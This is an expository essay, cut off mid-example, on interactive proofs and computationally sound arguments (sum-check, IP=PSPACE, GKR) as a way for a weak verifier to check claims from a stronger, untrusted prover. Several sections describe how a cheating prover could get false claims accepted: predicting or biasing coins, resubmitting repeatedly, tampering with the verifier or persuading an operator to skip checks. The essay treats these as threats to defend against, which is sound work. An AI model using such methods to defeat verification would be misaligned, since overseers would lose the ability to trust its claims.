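# Interactive proofs and computationally sound arguments as assurance against a stronger prover

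## What it means to check a claim from a stronger party

Interactive proofs and arguments are protocols in which a prover convinces a verifier that a mathematical statement is true. The verifier has little computing power and does not trust the prover, which may be much more powerful. Computer scientists have studied these protocols since 1985, at first for cryptography and complexity theory and later for outsourced computing. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which a client hands a computation to a remote machine and checks the answer with much less effort than redoing it would take. In an interactive proof, a false statement almost certainly fails the check, whatever the prover's computing power. In an argument, this holds only if the prover cannot solve some problem that researchers believe to be hard.

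A complete written proof from a distrusted party can be too long to check. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990) illustrates this with a fable. King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies, using only pairs who like each other. The magician Merlin sees at once that no such matching exists, and he writes out a proof with one diagram for each of the 150! possible matchings, highlighting an unsuitable pair in each. The proof is correct but useless to Arthur, because 150! has 263 digits. Merlin then finds a proof that Arthur can check quickly, a group of 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies. Next Arthur asks for a seating order at the Round Table in which all neighbours get along. Merlin sees that there is none, but he knows no short proof, and a widely held conjecture implies that some claims of this kind have none.

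Any limited agent is in Arthur's position when it takes proposals from a powerful searcher it cannot trust. It cannot repeat the search and may not be able to read everything the search produced, but it can ask questions and choose them at random.

### The definitions

A statement is the exact formal claim that the verifier checks. It usually has the form "x belongs to the set L", where L might be the set of all pairs of graphs that differ in structure, or the form "circuit C outputs y on input x". The guarantee covers only this formal claim. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic computing problems, are different. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, verified both, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. The formal proofs ran to 73,000 and 440,000 lines. An article in the Chinese technology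 outlet 新智元, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), points out that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the theorem in the paper, with no premise missing and no definition changed. A person has to compare the two. In the protocols below, whoever writes down the statement must likewise check that it matches the intended claim.

Given a statement, the prover and the verifier exchange messages, the verifier tosses coins along the way, and at the end it accepts or rejects. Its running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of x. The protocol is an interactive proof for L if it meets two conditions:

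- Completeness: if x belongs to L, the verifier accepts with high probability after talking with the honest prover.
- Soundness: if x does not belong to L, then whatever strategy the prover follows, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε.

The number ε is the soundness error. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gave the first formal definition and required the probability of a wrong verdict to shrink faster than 1/n^k for every constant k as the input length n grows. The University of Washington lecture notes *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* require only that ε be below 1/2. The difference hardly matters, because repeating the protocol reduces the error.

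The probability in the soundness condition is taken over the verifier's own coin tosses, with x fixed. The condition does not assume that the prover is usually honest or that false statements are rare. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier need not know the prover's program and need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. The definition requires the prover to establish true claims that x is in L, but the protocol need not provide a way to show that x is outside L.

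### Written proofs as a special case

An ordinary written proof fits the same template. Umans's lecture slides, *Interactive Proofs*, define it by requiring that every true assertion have a proof that the verifier accepts, that no false assertion have one, and that the verifier run in polynomial time. The prover sends a single string, the verifier asks no questions and tosses no coins, and both kinds of error are zero. The sets with such proof systems make up the class NP.

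Four complexity classes recur in this subject. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^k steps on inputs of size n, for some fixed k. NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the prime factors of a large number looks hard, for example, but checking proposed factors takes only a multiplication. Most researchers think that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in early December 2026. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the sets whose members have written proofs of up to exponential length. A checker can verify these proofs in exponential time, but a polynomial-time verifier cannot read the longest ones in full. Each class includes the one before it.

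Interaction lets a verifier check claims beyond NP only if the verifier uses randomness and tolerates a small chance of accepting a false claim. If the verifier is deterministic, the prover can predict every question, write out the whole exchange beforehand and hand it over as an ordinary proof. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note this in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), along with the less obvious fact that protocols with zero soundness error also cover only NP. If no sequence of coin tosses can lead the verifier to accept a false statement, the prover can choose the coin tosses too, and the transcript again serves as a written proof. When randomness and a small chance of error are allowed, a single prover of unlimited power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true statement in PSPACE.

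### Graph non-isomorphism

The standard first example, from a paper by Goldreich and colleagues, is proving that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. The renaming itself is a short proof that two graphs are isomorphic. To prove that they are not, the prover would have to rule out every renaming, and n vertices allow n! of them. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether such claims always had short written proofs.

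Let the two graphs be G0 and G1, and let the prover claim that they are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and gets a bit b, either 0 or 1.
2. It renames the vertices of Gb at random and sends the resulting graph H to the prover.
3. The prover answers with a bit, its statement of which graph H came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer equals b.

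If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can find out which. It answers correctly every time, so completeness is perfect.

Now suppose the claim is false. For example, let both graphs be paths through the same four vertices, with the names in a different order. There are 24 ways to rename four vertices, and a path is the same read from either end, so the verifier can send 12 different graphs, each with probability 1/12. The 12 graphs and their probabilities are the same whether the verifier started from G0 or G1, so when the prover receives H, the chance that b was 1 is still 1/2.

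The same reasoning works for isomorphic graphs of any size. A random renaming of G0 and a random renaming of G1 have identical distributions, so H carries no information about b. The prover's answer can depend only on H and its own coin flips. Any rule for producing that answer matches b with probability at most 1/2, however long it takes to compute, so the soundness proof needs no limit on the prover's running time. Even a prover that can test all n! renamings will find only that H is isomorphic to both graphs.

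The argument depends on keeping b secret, since a prover that saw b in the protocol above would always pass. The two groups that invented interactive proofs in 1985 differed on whether to allow such secrecy. In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier may hide its coins. Babai, working independently, defined Arthur–Merlin games, in which Merlin sees every toss and Arthur's messages are nothing but random strings. According to Babai and Moran (1988), Babai wanted the smallest extension of NP that would accommodate certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser and colleagues wanted the widest class of statements that a verifier could check efficiently. Soon after the two models appeared, Goldwasser and Sipser showed that hiding the coins does not extend the range of provable statements. Any protocol with hidden coins has a counterpart with public coins that needs only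 two more messages. Graph non-isomorphism therefore has a public-coin protocol too, though it is less simple than the one above.

### Reducing the error by repetition

An error of 1/2 is too high to be useful, but repetition reduces it. If the verifier plays k rounds with fresh coin flips and accepts only when every answer is right, a cheating prover has to guess k independent bits, so its chance of success is at most 2^-k. That bound is 1/1,024 for ten rounds and less than 10^-30 for a hundred. In the version that Goldreich and colleagues published, the verifier sends all its scrambled graphs in one message and the prover returns all its bits in another, so the exchange takes two messages however small the error is.

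If the honest prover sometimes fails, requiring it to pass every play would reject too many true statements, so the verifier takes a majority vote instead. Suppose a true statement passes a single play with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong majority after k plays is at most e^(-k/18), which falls below 1/1,024 after about 125 plays. This is many more than ten, but the error still falls exponentially with k while the work grows only in proportion to k.

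### Every prover, or every prover within a time limit

The soundness condition can be written with its quantifiers in view:

- Statistical soundness: for every x outside L, and for every prover P*, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε.
- Computational soundness: for every x outside L, and for every prover P* running in time at most T, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε.

Both soundness conditions fix the verifier before the prover, so a cheating prover may know the verifier's full program and choose its strategy to suit. The only thing it cannot know in advance is how the verifier's coins will fall. Soundness for an interactive proof holds against every prover, while computational soundness holds only against provers that run for at most time T. A prover that runs longer may succeed every time. In practice, proofs of computational soundness also have to assume that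 the relevant problems are hard, which nobody can yet prove.

*Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) gives a small example of a test of this kind. The test uses a function f that permutes the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to invert. The challenger picks a random string y and accepts any x with f(x) = y. An attacker with unlimited time can always win by trying all 2^n strings, but a polynomial-time attacker almost never wins, provided that f is hard to invert. A winning answer always exists in this test, and only the difficulty of finding it protects the challenger, whereas a cheating prover in the graph protocol has no winning strategy.

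Chaum and, independently, Brassard and Crépeau introduced the weaker kind of soundness to the subject, and the three combined their approaches in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988). The paper considers a prover who knows how to satisfy a logical formula and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the solution. The main tool is a commitment, a message that fixes a hidden value so that the sender can reveal it later but cannot change it. In each round the prover scrambles the truth tables of a circuit for the formula and commits to every entry. The verifier then randomly asks the prover either to open everything, which shows that the tables were scrambled correctly, or to open one row of each table, which shows a consistent computation that ends in "true". If the formula has no solution, the prover can prepare for one request but not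 both, so the error is again 1/2 per round and 2^-k after k rounds.

That bound holds only as long as the prover cannot break the commitments. In some versions of the protocol, their security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of the related discrete logarithm problem. A prover who could solve the problem quickly enough could open a commitment to whichever value met the verifier's demand. The prover would have to solve it while the protocol is running because, as Brassard and colleagues point out, it is too late to cheat once the exchange is over.

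For a few years authors called both kinds of protocol "interactive proofs", which caused much confusion. In *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, Brassard and Crépeau (1990) proposed the name "argument" for any protocol in which the verifier's confidence must rest on an assumption, including assumptions about physics or about two provers being unable to communicate. Later usage is narrower. Goldreich and colleagues already reserve the word for protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing time. Protocol designers first accepted this weaker guarantee for the sake of secrecy, and later also for brevity, once hash functions made it possible to build arguments far shorter than the computations being verified.

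### Soundness error is not the chance that an accepted claim is false

Soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts, given that the statement is false. An agent deciding what to believe usually wants the probability that the statement is false, given that the verifier accepted it. To calculate this from the soundness error, the agent needs to know how common true statements were before the check.

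Suppose a searcher submits a million claims, only one of them true, to a verifier with soundness error ε = 2^-10. If the searcher cheats as well as the protocol allows, about 977 of the 999,999 false claims will pass on average. The true claim also passes, so only one of about 978 accepted claims is true, even though the verifier rejects more than 99.9% of the false ones. In general, if a share p of the claims is true and true claims always pass, the false share among accepted claims can be as high as ε(1 − p) / (p + ε(1 − p)). Keeping that share to 1% in this example requires a soundness error of about 10^-8, which takes 27 rounds of the graph protocol instead of ten.

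Babai and Moran make the same move from one probability to the other when they discuss a randomised test for prime numbers. If a 300-digit number N were composite, each run of the test would expose it with probability more than 1/2, so it would survive 1,000 runs with probability below 2^-1000. They conclude that the odds against N being composite are overwhelming. This is fair for 1,000 runs, since no plausible starting odds could outweigh 2^-1000, but it would not be fair for ten. Only about one in 690 numbers of that size is prime, so if composites survived ten runs as often as the bound allows, roughly two in five of the random numbers that passed would be composite.

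A dishonest prover can also change the odds, before any checking, that a claim is true, because it chooses what to submit and may produce false claims with no effort. If the verifier lets it resubmit one false claim with fresh coins each time, an error of 2^-10 per attempt gives it up to a 63% chance of at least one acceptance in 1,024 attempts. The verifier can correct for this with little extra work, since each extra round of the graph protocol halves the error, but it has to set the error with the number of attempts in mind. Models of agents that act on proposals they have formally checked also have to account for this.

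### A fact about polynomials

The graph protocol relies on a symmetry specific to graphs. Protocols for general computations instead rely on algebra to catch false claims, and mostly on one elementary fact.

They work over a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The integers modulo a prime are the usual example. Modulo 7, 3 times 5 is 15, which leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Two different polynomials of degree at most d over such a field agree on at most d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. Modulo 7, for instance, x² and 3x + 5 agree only at x = 1 and x = 2.

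Two different polynomials of degree at most d over a field of N elements agree at a randomly chosen point with probability at most d/N. For degree 1,000 and a field of about 2^61 elements, that probability is less than one in 10^15. So if a prover states a false polynomial, it is wrong at almost every point, even if it is right at the few points the verifier might think to check. A verifier that can learn the true value at one random point will very probably detect the error.

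## How one prover of unlimited power can be held to the truth

Often the verifier cannot compute the true value at even one point, because the polynomial is a sum with too many terms for it to add up. In the sum-check protocol, the prover states the value and then defends it. Each round reduces the claim to one about a sum with half as many terms, until the verifier can check what remains itself. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced the method, and much of the later work on interactive proofs builds on it.

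### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in v variables over a finite field F, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover claims that H is the sum of g over all 2^v ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables the sum has about 10^30 terms. The verifier can evaluate g at any single point, but it cannot add up all the terms. The protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial g1(X) in one variable. An honest prover obtains it by writing X for x1 and summing g over the 0/1 values of all the other variables.
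2. The verifier checks that g1 has degree at most d and that g1(0) + g1(1) = H. It then draws a random field element r1 and sends it to the prover.
3. The claim is now that g1(r1) equals the sum of g(r1, x2, …, xv) over the remaining variables. This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer, so the prover sends g2(X), the verifier checks that g2(0) + g2(1) = g1(r1) and draws r2, and so on.
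4. After v rounds there is nothing left to sum. The claim is that g(r1, …, rv) equals gv(rv). The verifier computes g(r1, …, rv) itself and accepts if the two agree.

For 100 variables of degree 3, the prover sends 400 field elements in all and the verifier sends at most 100.

An honest prover always passes. If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most vd/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. A false claim forces the prover to send a false polynomial, because the honest one would not sum to the claimed value and would fail the check. The false polynomial agrees with the honest one at no more than d points. Unless the verifier draws one of those points, the next claim is also false and the prover has to lie again. Babai describes Merlin as driven from one lie to the next until Arthur catches him on a claim that Arthur can check himself.

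### An example with 101 elements

For example, the formula "x1 or x2" is true for three of the four settings of its variables. Over the integers modulo 101, the polynomial g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2 is 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so its sum over the four 0/1 inputs is 3.

An honest prover claims that the sum is 3 and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), which is X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 (1 + 2) and draws r1, say 5. The claim is now that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6. The prover sends g(5, X) = 5 − 4X, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 (5 + 1). The verifier then draws r2, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 itself and also gets 78, so it accepts.

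Now suppose the prover claims 4. It cannot send X + 1, because 1 + 2 is not 4. It needs another line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2X + 1, which agrees with X + 1 only at 0. If the verifier draws r1 = 0, the remaining claim is true and the prover can finish honestly. If the verifier draws 5, the prover's line gives 11 where the true value is 6, so the prover must now claim that the remaining sum is 11. It might send X + 5, since 5 + 6 = 11, but this agrees with the honest 5 − 4X only at 0. If the verifier then draws r2 = 7, the prover's line gives 12 but the formula gives 78, so the verifier rejects.

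The prover has two chances of at most 1/101 each, so the error is at most 2/101, a little under 2%. The best strategy succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)², or 201/10,201. This is slightly less than 2/101 because the second chance matters only when the first has failed. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) refines the general bound by similarly tracking the error from round to round.

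In practice the verifier would use a much larger field, such as one with 2^61 − 1 elements (a prime number, about 2.3 × 10^18). The same two rounds then have an error below 10^-18. For a polynomial with 100 variables and degree 3 in each, the bound is 300/|F|, or about 1.3 × 10^-16. With this larger field, the verifier has to calculate with 61-bit numbers instead of 7-bit ones.

### Turning formulas into polynomials

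The polynomial for "x1 or x2" comes from a general translation called arithmetisation. "Not y" becomes 1 − y, "y and z" becomes yz, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. At 0/1 inputs the polynomial has the same value as the formula. At other inputs its values have no logical meaning, but the verifier needs them because it evaluates the polynomial at random points. The translation requires the written formula, so it can't be applied to a function that the verifier can only query.

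With arithmetisation, a prover can certify how many assignments satisfy a formula, although the best known algorithms for counting them take exponential time. If the formula contains S occurrences of variables, the polynomial's degrees in the individual variables sum to at most S. The verifier therefore accepts a false count with probability at most S/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field, and needs about S steps to evaluate the polynomial. For a formula with 60 variables and a million occurrences, this probability is below 10^-12 in the field of 2^61 − 1 elements. The field must have more elements than the largest possible count, because otherwise two different counts could be equal in the field, as 3 and 104 are modulo 101.

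A certified count of zero proves that a formula has no solution. In Babai's fable, Merlin knew no short proof for this kind of claim when Arthur asked for a seating order. He solves the problem with the version of the protocol that Lund and colleagues found first, which certifies the permanent of a matrix instead. If a table has a 1 wherever a knight and a lady like each other and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of perfect matchings. For the seating problem, Merlin writes down a matrix with 103,680,300 rows whose permanent is 2^43,200,000 times the number of acceptable seating orders. He then offers to convince Arthur, with confidence 1 − 2^-1000, that the permanent is zero.

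The permanent protocol uses a random point to merge two claims into one. A permanent is a weighted sum of the permanents of smaller matrices, so the verifier first asks for those. To merge the claims about two matrices C and D, it asks for the polynomial f(x) = per(C + x(D − C)), where per denotes the permanent, and checks it against the claimed values at x = 0 and x = 1. It then draws a random number a and keeps only the claim about C + a(D − C). If either original claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeating these steps shrinks the matrices until one with a single entry remains. Lund and colleagues prove that the error for an N × N matrix is below N³/p, where p is a prime larger than N!. For 150 knights and 150 ladies, the error is less than 10^-256.

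### From counting to everything in PSPACE

Before this protocol, according to Lund and colleagues, theoretical computer scientists generally believed that interactive proofs reached little further than NP. The four researchers announced their result by e-mail on 13 December 1989, and many others immediately began trying to extend it to PSPACE. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that it does extend that far. Mittmann dates this proof to 26 December 1989.

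Shamir's extension concerns quantified formulas, which have the form "for every x1 there is an x2 such that for every x3 … the formula φ is true". Such a formula describes a game in which two players take turns setting variables, and it is true if the player who wants φ to hold can always win. Any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory can be translated efficiently into whether such a formula is true, so a protocol for these formulas covers all of PSPACE.

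The quantifiers also become arithmetic. If P(x) is the polynomial for the part of the formula after the quantifier, "for every x" becomes P(0) · P(1), and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). The prover claims that the whole expression equals 1. As in sum-check, the two parties remove one quantifier per round, but the verifier checks a product instead of a sum.

Adding two polynomials never raises the degree, but multiplying two polynomials of equal degree doubles it, so the degree can double with every quantifier. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, puts the possible degree at 2^n · 3m for n quantifiers and a formula of m clauses with three literals each. With 100 quantifiers, the prover's first message could have more than 10^30 coefficients, too many for the verifier to read.

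The remedy is to lower every exponent to 1, which doesn't change the truth value of the formula because any power of x, such as x^5, equals x when x is 0 or 1. Shamir kept the degrees low by adding dummy variables. Shen then found a simpler method, which Katz presents, in which the protocol uses a separate round to lower an exponent.

A small example shows why this step needs its own round. The polynomial for "x1 differs from x2" is x1 + x2 − 2x1x2. Multiplying its values at x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 gives the polynomial for "x1 differs from every x2", which is x1(1 − x1) = x1 − x1². Lowering the exponent turns this into x1 − x1 = 0, which is correct when x1 is 0 or 1, since neither differs from both 0 and 1. At other values of x1, however, the two polynomials differ. At x1 = 5 the original gives −20, or 81 modulo 101, while the reduced one gives 0.

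Suppose the verifier is checking the claim that the reduced polynomial is 0 at the point 5. The prover sends the original polynomial, X − X². The verifier replaces X² with X, checks that the result is 0 at 5, and draws a fresh random point for the next claim, which is about the original polynomial. If the claim about the reduced polynomial was false, the true original polynomial would fail this check, so the prover has to send a false one, which the fresh point will probably expose.

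The protocol lowers the exponents of all the open variables between one quantifier and the next, so no message has degree above 2, except in the last n rounds, where the degree can reach 3m. Katz adds up the errors and gets (3mn + n²)/|F|. For n = 100 quantifiers and m = 1,000 clauses, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds, and its error in the field of 2^61 − 1 elements is about 1.3 × 10^-13. The honest prover may need exponential time, and *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) is about reducing that time.

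### Why one prover cannot convince a verifier of more

Interactive proofs with a single prover exist only for languages in PSPACE. All possible conversations about a statement x form a tree. Each conversation ends in acceptance, worth 1, or rejection, worth 0. Where the prover speaks next, the value of a position is the highest value of the positions that could follow. Where the verifier speaks next, it is their average, weighted by how likely each message is. The value at the root is the highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve. A program can calculate it by going through the tree one branch at a time and remembering only the current branch. This may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. The root value is high if x belongs to L and low if it does not, so the program decides membership in L. Babai credits this half of the theorem to an earlier result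 by Papadimitriou.

A program with polynomial memory can search the tree for the best strategy against any given verifier, so a cheating prover gains nothing from abilities beyond PSPACE. Even if a prover can decide membership in a set outside PSPACE, every protocol for that set with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier either rejects some true statements too often or accepts some false ones too often.

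### Why the prover's power does not affect soundness

Lund and colleagues define a prover as "an arbitrary map" from the statement and the questions so far to an answer. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) similarly defines the prover as a function of the current claim, the previous random value and its own memory. Both definitions restrict only what the prover has seen when it answers. They don't limit how long the function takes to compute, or even require it to be computable.

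The soundness proof for sum-check does not need a stricter definition. Suppose the claim at the start of a round is false, and let s be the honest polynomial for that round. The polynomial g and the earlier random values determine s, whatever the prover does. The values of s at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum, not the claimed one, so any polynomial h that passes the verifier's check must differ from s. This step is only arithmetic, so it holds however the prover found h.

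The verifier checked that h has degree at most d, and s has degree at most d because g does, so h and s agree on at most d points, even if only an unlimited prover could have found h. The verifier draws r uniformly from the field after receiving h, so r is one of those points with probability at most d/|F|. Adding up this probability over v rounds gives the bound vd/|F|, even if the prover adapts each message to everything it has seen. If no draw hits such a point, the last claim is false, and the verifier detects this by evaluating g itself.

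The prover can choose only h. It can use computing power to decide which d points to bet on, but the verifier is equally likely to draw any point. In the example with 101 elements, a prover working with pencil and paper can reach the maximum of 201/10,201. The bound would hold even if P equaled NP. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the bound in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, without any hardness assumption.

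The proof does rely on three other premises: that the prover cannot predict the coins, that the statement is fixed before the verifier tosses them, and that the verifier carries out every step correctly.

### Coins that the prover cannot predict

Suppose the prover in the example claims 4 and knows in advance that r1 will be 5. It needs a line aX + b that passes the first check, which requires a + 2b = 4, and that takes the true value at X = 5, which requires 5a + b = 6. Modulo 101, the solution is a = 57, b = 24. The prover sends 57X + 24, the verifier draws 5, and the remaining claim is true. The prover then answers honestly and passes whatever r2 is.

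The equations have a solution for every value of r1 except 51, which is 1/2 in this field because 2 × 51 = 102 = 1. On any line, the values at 0 and 1 add up to twice the value at 1/2, so a false sum forces a false value there. The exception disappears when the protocol allows messages of degree 2 or more. A larger field does not help against a leaked coin, since the prover solves the same two equations with bigger numbers.

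Sum-check is a public-coin protocol, unlike the graph protocol above, because the verifier needs to keep each coin secret only until it receives the prover's polynomial for that round.

Biased coins raise the error in proportion to the bias. To draw a number modulo 101 from fair coin tosses, a verifier might read seven bits as a number from 0 to 127 and take the remainder after division by 101. The values from 0 to 26 would then come up twice as often as the rest. The prover that sends 2X + 1 would win the first round with probability 1/64 instead of 1/101. Lund and colleagues avoid this by discarding numbers that are too large and drawing again. Their verifier accepts if it runs out of attempts, which adds only slightly to the error.

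Programs commonly produce "random" numbers by stretching a short random seed with a fixed algorithm, which creates a subtler weakness. If the seed has 32 bits, a prover that has seen r1 can try all four billion seeds and will very probably know r2 before it has to answer. No realistic computer could search through all 256-bit seeds, but a prover with unlimited power could. The protocol then becomes an argument, whose soundness depends on how hard the generator is to predict. The same is true if the verifier derives its coins from a hash function. To keep the statistical guarantee, the verifier needs physical randomness for every coin.

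### A fixed statement and a correct verifier

In the honest run of the example, the verifier computed only one value from the formula, 78 at the point (5, 7). In total, 101³ = 1,030,301 polynomials with degree at most 1 in each of the two variables have that value there, and 3 is the correct sum for only 10,201 of them. If the prover could name the polynomial after seeing the coins, it could pair the same messages with a polynomial that has a different sum, and the verifier would accept a false statement. The verifier must therefore record the polynomial and the claimed sum before it draws r1. This needs particular care when the prover supplies part of the statement, such as a program it has written or data it has collected.

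The verifier also has to perform all of its checks. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* notes that the soundness proof requires the degree check. Without it, the prover claiming 4 could send X + 2 − X^100. This polynomial passes the check on the sum because its values at 0 and 1 are both 2. Modulo 101, X^100 equals 1 for every X except 0, so the polynomial also agrees with the honest X + 1 at 100 of the 101 points. The prover would therefore win the first round with probability 100/101.

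The theorem applies only to a verifier that runs as written. A prover that can alter the verifier's memory, or persuade its operator to skip a check, can get a false claim accepted even though the theorem is true. The verifier can be a small program, which makes it easier to protect. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, needed about 400 lines of C++ for their protocol. A user of their system has to trust the verifier but not the far more complicated program that finds the answers.

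### Certifying a probability

Because a statement can take the form "the sum of g is 28", the same protocol can certify quantities, including probabilities. Suppose that a machine has two parts that fail independently, the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2, and that the machine stops if either part fails. Let x1 and x2 be 1 when the corresponding part fails. To stay with whole numbers, give the first part weight 1 for failing and 9 for working, and the second part weight 2 for failing and 8 for working. The polynomials 9 − 8x1 and 8 − 6x2 produce these weights. The prover then has to defend the sum of

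(x1 + x2 − x1x2)(9 − 8x1)(8 − 6x2)

over the four 0/1 inputs. The three inputs at which the machine stops contribute 18, 8 and 2, which makes 28. All the weights together come to 100, so the probability is 0.28. The honest first message is (9 − 8X)(8X + 2), with values 18 at 0 and 10 at 1. Each variable now has degree 2, so the error modulo 101 is at most 4/101. A verifier that needs to know only whether the probability is below 0.3 can have the exact figure certified and make the comparison itself. The check covers the calculation, while the figures 0.1 and 0.2 are part of the statement.

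Larger models work the same way. *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021) computes the probability that a system moving at random between states reaches a target state within a given number of steps. Each state at each time step has a coin variable that determines where the system goes next. Every satisfying assignment of the resulting formula describes one path to the target, and the weighted sum over all such assignments is the probability of reaching it. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), language-model agents act as provers for weighted sums of this type over at least 2^288 assignments. A false polynomial goes undetected in a round with probability at most 5/p, where p is the size of the field.

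Sums of this size can exceed the number of elements in a convenient field. A larger field solves this but slows every calculation. Couillard and colleagues describe another solution, in which the prover states the sum as an exact whole number before the verifier chooses the field at random. Two different whole numbers are equal modulo a prime only if the prime divides their difference, and few primes of the right size do. The random choice of field adds a further chance of error, but roughly doubling the number of bits in the field's size keeps that chance as small as the existing error.

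Couillard and colleagues' solver, blic, counts the satisfying assignments of quantified formulas using arithmetic in the field of 2^61 − 1 elements. Its protocol begins by evaluating a polynomial with every variable set to 1/2. When no variable has an exponent above 1, this gives the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For "x1 or x2", the share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. Setting x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.2 instead gives 0.28, the probability that the machine stops.

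The researchers compared blic with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes out a conventional proof, on formulas that describe a domino-placing game. For the largest formulas, the written proofs were about 7,500 MiB each, and PGBDDQ's checker took about an hour and a half per proof. With blic, the prover and verifier exchanged about 130 MiB, and the verifier needed about one second. Part of the time difference arises because the checker is written in Python. The verifier's error probability was at most 10^-9.2, and each repetition multiplies that bound by another 10^-9.2. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a symbolic model checker, which engineers use to check whether a hardware or software design can ever reach a forbidden state.

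## What the honest prover must be able to do

Completeness, unlike soundness, assumes that the prover can carry out the honest strategy. In the protocol for PSPACE, this strategy can take exponential time. For a computation that uses M bits of memory, *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* gives the honest prover's time as 2^Ω(M log M), so the exponent grows at least in proportion to M log M. A computation with 20 bits of memory, counting its position in the input, has about a million possible states, so it either stops within about a million steps or runs forever. If the constant in the exponent were 1, proving its result would take about 2^86 steps.

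A proposer can therefore be strong enough to find a good proposal but too weak to prove that it is good. Suppose a searcher designs a machine with 60 parts that fails with probability below 0.3. A few thousand simulated runs give the searcher good evidence of this, but to prove this bound by sum-check, the searcher may have to add up 2^60 terms, about 10^18. If it cannot, a verifier that insists on proof has to reject a good design, even though the lack of a proof is almost no evidence against the claim.

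### Proofs with an efficient honest prover

In *Delegating Computation* (2017, first published in shorter form in 2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked for protocols in which the honest prover is efficient too. In *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017), Goldreich calls a protocol doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time. Soundness must still hold against every prover. Such protocols exist only for problems that the verifier could solve by itself in polynomial time, so their benefit is to reduce the verifier's work, say from n³ steps to n.

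Some written proofs already meet this standard. In Babai's fable, a matching algorithm can find the group of 79 knights in polynomial time, and Arthur only has to count. Interaction makes this possible for claims without an obvious short proof, such as the claim that a network contains no triangle (three vertices that are all joined to each other). A network with 1,024 vertices has about a billion ordered triples to rule out, but the table of which vertices are joined has only about a million entries.

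To use sum-check, the parties turn the table into a polynomial. A low-degree extension of a table is a polynomial that agrees with every entry and also has values outside the table. For a table with entries a and b at positions 0 and 1, the simplest one is a + (b − a)X. Ten bits can number 1,024 vertices, so the edge table has an extension A with 20 variables and degree 1 in each. The prover then shows that the sum of A(x, y)·A(y, z)·A(z, x) over all triples is zero. The summed polynomial has 30 variables and degree 2 in each, so in the field of 2^61 − 1 elements the error is at most 60/|F|, or about 2.6 × 10^-17. The prover's work is roughly proportional to the number of triples. At the end the verifier needs three values of A, each of which it can compute in one pass over the table.

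### The GKR protocol, layer by layer

Most computations lack the convenient formula that the triangle problem has. The Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR) protocol works on any computation written as a layered circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The size S is the number of gates and the depth d is the number of layers. The verifier cannot compute the extension of a middle layer, because that would mean running the circuit. It therefore asks the prover for one value of the extension and makes the prover justify that value with a claim about the next layer down.

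Take a circuit with the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The middle layer multiplies the first two and the last two, which gives 6 and 20, and the output gate adds these to get 26. Working modulo 101, the prover claims that the output is 26, and the protocol goes as follows:

1. *From the output to the middle layer.* The extension of the middle layer is 6 + 14X, which is 6 at 0 and 20 at 1. The prover sends this line. The verifier checks that the two values add up to 26 and draws a random point, say 5. The claim is now that the middle layer's extension equals 76 at the point 5.
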